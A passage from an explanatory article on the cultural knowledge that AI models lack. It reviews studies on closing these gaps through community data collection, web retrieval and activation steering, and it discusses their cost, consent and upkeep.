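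A chatbot's omissions may do little harm where families still teach their children to make dishes such as banku. The risk may be greater for people who have nobody to teach them, such as some children of emigrants. Aeon's *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge* (2025) argues that popular models favour Western and institutional knowledge over oral traditions and skills that people learn by doing. It cites a study in which about half of ChatGPT queries were requests for information or practical guidance. If people increasingly learn about the world from chatbots, these omissions could matter more.

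Despite these concerns, translation and automatic writing tools can widen access to knowledge. University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* notes that Wikimedia's translation tool covers more than 70 languages that the other services it uses do not, including 27 that have no Wikipedia yet. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automatic article writing, predicts that such tools will greatly benefit communities with small Wikipedias, though it is unclear where models would find references for the articles. Translation can also bring knowledge from other languages into English. *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias* (Taylor, 2026) found that 2.3 million of the 5.4 million research publications it studied appeared only in editions other than English. Good translations of the articles citing those publications would help readers who know only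 English, but a small edition made up mostly of translated English articles would contribute little that the English edition lacks.

A community may not want access, or may want it only on its own terms. Baker (2026), in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, reports that developers across Inuit Nunangat, the Inuit homeland in Canada, are still building Inuktitut language technology but want it to remain community-owned to guard against malicious uses of AI. Consent can also differ within one dataset. For their Yiddish collection, Katz and colleagues used digitised books under an agreement with the Yiddish Book Center, but gathered forum posts from public pages and removed the usernames.

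Other communities restrict access to some knowledge. Some Aboriginal Australian peoples, for example, allow only initiated members to learn certain ceremonies and designs. A model's lack of information about these is a documentation gap, but filling it could do more harm than leaving it. The same could be true of the invented village's smoked-crab porridge if families reserve the recipe for their own naming ceremonies. A web search could not show whether the villagers keep the recipe private or have just never posted it.

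## Community collection, web search and steering: attempts to close the gaps

Only the villagers could answer that question, and asking people directly is the most obvious way to close a documentation gap. Researchers have tried this and two other methods. Retrieval, in which software searches for relevant text and adds it to the prompt before the model answers, may help with a learning gap. For a default gap, developers can try steering, which changes the model's internal numbers while it writes.

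### DOSA: a guessing game in 18 Indian states

In *DOSA* (2024), Seth, Ahuja and colleagues worked with 260 people to collect "social artifacts", meaning dishes, rituals, crafts, places and other things that members of a culture recognise as their own. They began by asking people to name five artifacts that mattered in their state and that many others there would know. Karya, a company that pays low-income Indians for digital work, ran this survey, which produced 267 artifacts.

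Six new people from each state then played a version of the party game Taboo in pairs. One player described an artifact in up to five sentences without naming it, and the other had two guesses. The clues therefore recorded what local people consider distinctive. Players from Assam, for instance, described the *jappi* as bamboo headgear that farmers, fishermen and tea workers wear and that shops now also sell as a gift.

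After the game, the researchers asked what was missing from the list, and the players added 348 artifacts. They agreed that the survey's artifacts were important but said many were already popular across India. One player said the game had brought back things that are "very implicit to us".

The researchers gave four models the clues and the name of the state, and the models also had two guesses. GPT-4 did best overall. Its scores by state imply that it identified about 57% of the survey artifacts but only 28% of those added after the game. Part of this drop came from Assam, which supplied 56 of the added artifacts, because GPT-4 identified only 9% of these. If the added artifacts had come from the same mix of states as the survey artifacts, GPT-4 would have identified about 35% of them, which is still far below 57%.

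Poorer clues may explain some of it. Three people described each survey artifact during the games, while the later descriptions came from a conversation afterwards. Some clues could fit many things. Those for the *veshti*, a Tamil garment, describe it only as part of men's clothing and a kind of long cloth. Seth and colleagues don't report how often the human guessers succeeded, which would have shown how hard the clues were.

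Some of the wrong guesses do seem to reflect popularity. Models confused Teej and Karwa Chauth, festivals at which women fast for their husbands' long lives, even when the prompt named the state and included clues specific to the festival. Bollywood films have made Karwa Chauth, a Punjabi festival, widely known, while people celebrate Teej mainly in Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan. Since the prompt asked for one particular festival, a default gap cannot explain the mistake.

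All four models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. DOSA identified the gaps but did not try to close them. It published names and descriptions of 615 artifacts, which gives them a written record, but one more web page about each would probably have little effect on a model's training.

### PLACES: what a list of objects leaves out

DOSA collected names, and the later *Going PLACES* (2026) also collected situations, because its participants could write any prompt they liked. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues recruited students at four universities, in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, to find prompts that made image generators fail. At least 524 people submitted 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a faulty image.

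The researchers sorted the cultural references in the prompts using a thesaurus from the American Folklore Society. They compared PLACES with an earlier online challenge whose participants were mostly from North America. Cultural references appeared in 58% of the PLACES prompts, against 74% in the earlier challenge, but they covered a wider range of subjects, with more about food, places, rituals, social relations and law, and less about art.

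The generators produced vague or Westernised food when asked for banku or fufu, another Ghanaian staple, and burgers and french fries when asked for *vada pav*, an Indian potato snack in a bun. A prompt about a lawyer asleep in a "Boneshaker", a well-known type of Ghanaian truck, produced a bed. "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery" produced a white man operating on a sheep, a misreading similar to those of Arabic names in CAMeL-2.

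Participants also objected to images that would look fine to an outsider, such as Ga fishermen at work on a Tuesday, which is taboo, and a man waving with his left hand. A prompt about Indian children greeting their elders with respect produced a handshake, but the participant expected a child touching an elder's feet. Such rules are hard to record in a list of names like SCALE, so a model that knows every Ga dish and festival could still get them wrong.

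It is less clear what the model should have done about the fishermen, because the prompt specified a Tuesday. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how developers should respond in such cases. Their participants were looking for failures, so the dataset can't show how often image generators fail in ordinary use. All the participants were university students working with English instructions, so the prompts may miss things that older or rural people know.

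### CultureExplorer: asking about what a model is unsure of

Community collection wastes effort when people describe things models already know, as happened with more than half of DOSA's survey artifacts. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Culture Cartography* with CultureExplorer, a tool in which a person and a model build a tree of questions and answers together.

The tool starts from a topic such as gifts. GPT-3.5 generates up to five questions, which the person can edit, delete or replace. In the researchers' example, a Muslim woman from Java changes a question about Christmas gifts into one about gifts at Eid al-Fitr. The model then generates up to five answers, and the tool prompts it to check whether each is correct. The tool marks an answer as uncertain if the model gives "True" a probability of 0.4 or less. The person corrects the answers or writes new ones,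 and any answer can lead to further questions.

Nineteen Indonesians and nine Nigerians wrote 1,107 answers this way. For comparison, they also did ordinary annotation, in which they answered fixed questions. In both tasks, the researchers encouraged them to think of things that AI would not know.

The researchers then asked seven models the questions and kept asking for more examples until each model had given 100. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of the people's answers that appeared among the 100.

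| Model | Indonesia, ordinary annotation | Indonesia, CultureExplorer | Nigeria, ordinary annotation | Nigeria, CultureExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 91 | 85 | 92 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 66 | 83 | 70 |
| Qwen2 72B | 67 | 46 | 68 | 64 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 43 | 37 | 61 | 61 |

CultureExplorer's answers were harder for nearly every model, by up to 21 points. The paper's introduction mentions a difference of up to 42% from ordinary annotation, but that figure fits the comparison with answers written by a model. The choice of topics may also explain part of the difference, because the fixed questions were all about norms of behaviour, while people using the tool could pursue any subject.

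Ziems and colleagues describe the collected knowledge as missing from leading models, but R1 produced more than four-fifths of it when asked for 100 examples. Hardly any user would ask for that many, so most of these answers fall close to a default gap for R1. The answers R1 didn't produce are more likely to reflect a learning gap. One of them was *baseprah*, a communal meal in Borneo at which people of different social rank eat together.

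A model may have learned an answer even if it fails to give it after 100 examples. The researchers took 50 questions on which GPT-4o had missed at least one answer and asked GPT-4.5 more specific versions. A question about coming-of-age rituals, for example, became one about initiation rituals for Igbo women. GPT-4.5 found 72% of the missing Indonesian answers and 48% of the Nigerian ones. It was also a newer and larger model, so these results can't be attributed to the more specific wording alone.

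With web search, GPT-4o's score fell from 66% to 62% for Indonesia, which could be chance, and from 70% to 55% for Nigeria, which is very unlikely to be chance. Ziems and colleagues conclude that the answers are "Google-proof", meaning hard to find online. But with search, GPT-4o also missed some answers that it could give without it, so the test is better evidence of how the model used its search results than of what is on the web. The researchers suggest that search may have led the model to focus on the best-known examples. Someone would have to look for each answer by hand, in local languages as well as English and Indonesian, to find out whether it is online.

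### The 19.2-point gain

The researchers also used the collected answers as training data. Llama 3.1 8B then improved from 46.2% to 65.4% on the Indonesian questions in CulturalBench. This 19.2-point gain appears in the paper's summary, but there were only 26 questions, so the model went from 12 correct answers to 17. Training on the ordinary annotation produced the same score.

BLEnD gives a better comparison because it has more than 16,000 multiple-choice questions for each country, though many repeat the same facts. CultureExplorer's data raised Llama's score from 56.0% to 62.5% on Nigeria and from 66.5% to 73.6% on Indonesia. With data from ordinary annotation, Llama scored 59.3% and 73.2%. CultureExplorer therefore had a clear advantage of about 3 points on Nigeria and almost none on Indonesia. Qwen2 7B, which started with higher scores, gained less than a point on Nigeria and lost about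 a point on Indonesia.

Llama had not gone through post-training before the experiment, so some of its gain may come from practice in answering questions. Because the tests covered only the two countries in the training data, they can't show whether the benefit extends to Ghana or Malaysia.

### What retrieval can add

Retrieval requires no training. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions. The first searched a database the researchers assembled from four cultural datasets, including CUBE. The second searched the web through Google and worked only with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

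On BLEnD's multiple-choice questions about Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3% on its own, 62.9% with the best version of the database and 74.2% with web search. When asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, Gemini chose Real Madrid on its own, but with web search it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee football club. This looks like a learning gap that web search filled, although the search might have found BLEnD's own published answers.

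The database sometimes helped the model answer correctly even when it didn't contain the answer. For the football question, one version retrieved only a general text about sport in Ethiopia, which may have led the model to rule out teams from elsewhere. The main weakness was coverage. About a fifth of the entries in one source and a quarter in another concerned the United States, so the database had the same skew as the models it was meant to correct.

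A structured collection can work well when it contains the right facts. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) tested a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things, on multiple-choice questions about Latin America. The graph removed 72% of the model's errors, almost as many as ordinary retrieval. At that rate, a model that got 40% of the questions wrong would get about 11% wrong with the graph. A version designed with the benchmark in mind removed 78%, but that figure is a poor guide to how a graph would do on questions its makers had not anticipated.

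Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked Gemini for stories set in ten countries, and nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. Neither the database nor web search made a significant difference to the ratings. Both could add detail, such as specific dishes and games in a story about a Mexican family meal, but with web search Gemini sometimes summarised the subject instead of writing a story. Web search also made Gemini more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype instead of correctly answering that the nationality was unknown.

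### Where search fails

Even better search can't find knowledge that nobody has written down. *CORAL* (2026) presents a method that lets a model reword its queries and choose which Wikipedia editions to search. The method improved results overall but didn't help when Wikipedia lacked the answer. The paper points out that much cultural knowledge is practical or circulates only locally.

Retrieval can also fall short when the answers are available online. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,064 questions in 11 language groups, on subjects such as customs, beliefs and collective memory. Native speakers wrote them from local material, and each answer has at least one source with a web address. Without retrieval, the best of the 21 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 68% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 came second with 55%. Retrieval brought only limited and uneven gains on obscure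 facts.

One likely reason is the way search engines rank pages. They favor relevant pages and treat links from other sites as a sign of quality, so a festival with thousands of pages and links has an advantage over one with six. Someone who searches for a festival at which Indian women fast for their husbands will probably see Karwa Chauth before Teej, and a model that reads only the first few results may never reach Teej. Retrieval can then repeat the popularity skew it was supposed to correct. The same may have happened with some of the questions about American counties, where search made GPT-4.1 worse.

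Web search also depends on knowing what to search for. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) tests models with questions about videos from different cultures, and web search raised GPT-5's score only from 42.2 to 44.8. The main obstacle was recognising what the video showed. A person who films an unfamiliar dish at a market would likewise have little to search for without its name.

Retrieval has an advantage over training for rare artifacts because a model may need many copies of a fact to learn it, while a single good page is enough for retrieval if the search finds it. Community collections might therefore help more as searchable sources than as a tiny addition to a pretraining corpus. None of these studies tested community collections with search.

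### Steering, step by step

Steering adds no text to the prompt. The method in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, from March 2026, works as follows:

1. **Collect statements.** The researchers gathered 4,334 statements about life in 22 countries. About half came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the rest.
2. **Find features.** As the model reads each statement, a second program, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal numbers down into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature responds to one idea, such as tea or olive oil.
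3. **Select the informative ones.** The researchers keep the features that reveal most about which country a statement describes. They measure this by mutual information, *I*(*A*; *C*) = Σ *P*(*a*, *c*) log [*P*(*a*, *c*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*c*))], where *a* is the strength of a feature and *c* is the country. A feature for breakfast that is equally common in every country scores zero.
4. **Build a profile.** They average the strength of each selected feature over all the statements about a country.
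5. **Subtract the other countries.** The difference between one country's profile and the average profile of the others is the steering direction.
6. **Add it to the model.** They convert this direction back into the model's own internal numbers, as a vector **v**, and add it while the model writes: **h**′ = **h** + *α***v**. Here **h** is the model's normal state and *α* sets the strength of the push.

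In a made-up example from the paper, Japan's profile is 4.67 for rice, 0 for baseball and 1.67 for tea. The average of the American and British profiles is 0 for rice, 2.17 for baseball and 2.50 for tea. Subtracting this average from Japan's profile gives +4.67, −2.17 and −0.83, so steering towards Japan would make rice more likely and tea slightly less likely, even though people in Japan drink tea. The method favours whatever distinguishes a country from the others, which suits a request for something distinctive but could produce wrong answers on BLEnD, where the most common Ethiopian street food is chips.

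### Rarer answers without new training

The researchers tested the method on requests such as a recipe for a local dish or a story about a boy and his kite. When the prompt named no country, 60% of Gemma 2 9B's answers were closest to the American or British profile.

They then compared steering with simply adding "I am from" and the country's name to the prompt. Two language models judged which answer was more faithful to the culture and which mentioned rarer things, and a disagreement counted as a tie. Steering alone won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%. On rarity, it won 53% and lost 17%. Steering combined with the country's name beat the name alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

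The steering vector can push a model towards Thai themes, but it is very unlikely to contain the name of a particular dish or festival. If a steered model names a real artifact that it otherwise leaves out, the model must therefore have already learned about that artifact. The results are good evidence that some of the missing material is a default gap. Thailand showed one of the clearest effects, with 22 wins and one loss in 25 comparisons on rarity.

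But nobody checked that the rarer items were real or asked people from the 22 countries to judge the answers. Some of the published examples are unimpressive. With Thailand named in the prompt, Gemma described a sunset with palm trees and tropical flowers. Steering added monks, sticky rice and lemongrass, which are more specific but still well known. A steered product review for India, which an Indian reader might call a caricature, described a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" and "the mystical essence of spices". The judges gave it 7 out of 10 for faithfulness.

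The comparison is also biased towards steering, because for each country the researchers chose the weakest steering strength that scored better on faithfulness than naming the country did, provided the text stayed fluent. Even so, steering alone won only five comparisons on faithfulness for Egypt and lost 11, though steering combined with a prompt that named Egypt did better than that prompt alone. Russia's most distinctive features were mainly about sanctions and international relations, so steering towards Russia may add politics to answers on unrelated topics, such as recipes.

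A related approach is to write down models' hidden cultural knowledge. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly prompted models for customs in five countries and linked the answers into chains. Giving these chains to smaller models improved their cultural reasoning and stories. The chains were better in English, even for Chinese, Indonesian and Arab culture, which is consistent with a language gap. Translating the English chains might help close this gap.

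### Cost, consent and upkeep

Community collection costs the most per fact. CultureExplorer's annotators earned $20 an hour plus bonuses for their edits. DOSA's participants received vouchers worth 500 rupees (about $6) for a survey or a game of up to 90 minutes. PLACES paid its universities an average of $120–150 for each participant and supervisor. Its participants also risked seeing disturbing pictures from image generators. In Punjab, where the project paid for a mental health counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

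Good coverage depends on who is recruited as well as on funding. CultureExplorer recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and DOSA's survey required fluent English and 12 years of schooling. These criteria exclude many of the people most likely to know an unrecorded dish. Web search covers far more subjects at little cost per question, but only those that someone has written about. Steering is similarly limited, because the steering study used only countries with at least 500 statements in the original dataset, which left Egypt as the sole African country and excluded Indonesia.

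Collection is the only one of the three approaches in which researchers ask people before using what they know. Participants in *Culture Cartography* signed consent forms, and the researchers removed their names. PLACES publishes its prompts but reviews requests to see the images. Individual consent may still not be enough when knowledge belongs to a group. One villager could share a recipe that her neighbours want to keep private, and nobody could take it back once the dataset was public.

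These approaches also need upkeep. CultureExplorer looked for the weak points of GPT-3.5, and later models have different ones. Published answers can enter the training data of later models, which may help those models but means the answers can no longer test them fairly. A steering vector works only for the model it came from, so a new model needs a new autoencoder and new profiles. Steering also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give the public. Web search results update automatically, but they can come to include machine-written pages.

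There is little evidence that gains for one culture carry over to others. Steering towards Japan also moved answers closer to the profiles of South Korea and China. This could help where the countries share a custom, but it could also lead to errors like OLMo-7B's, which put South Koreans in kimonos. General skills may transfer better than facts, as in *The Culture Within*, where training on the norms of some countries helped with others. A model could learn from Ghanaian data to ask which region a cook comes from before suggesting dinner, but it would still need a source in each region for what people eat there.
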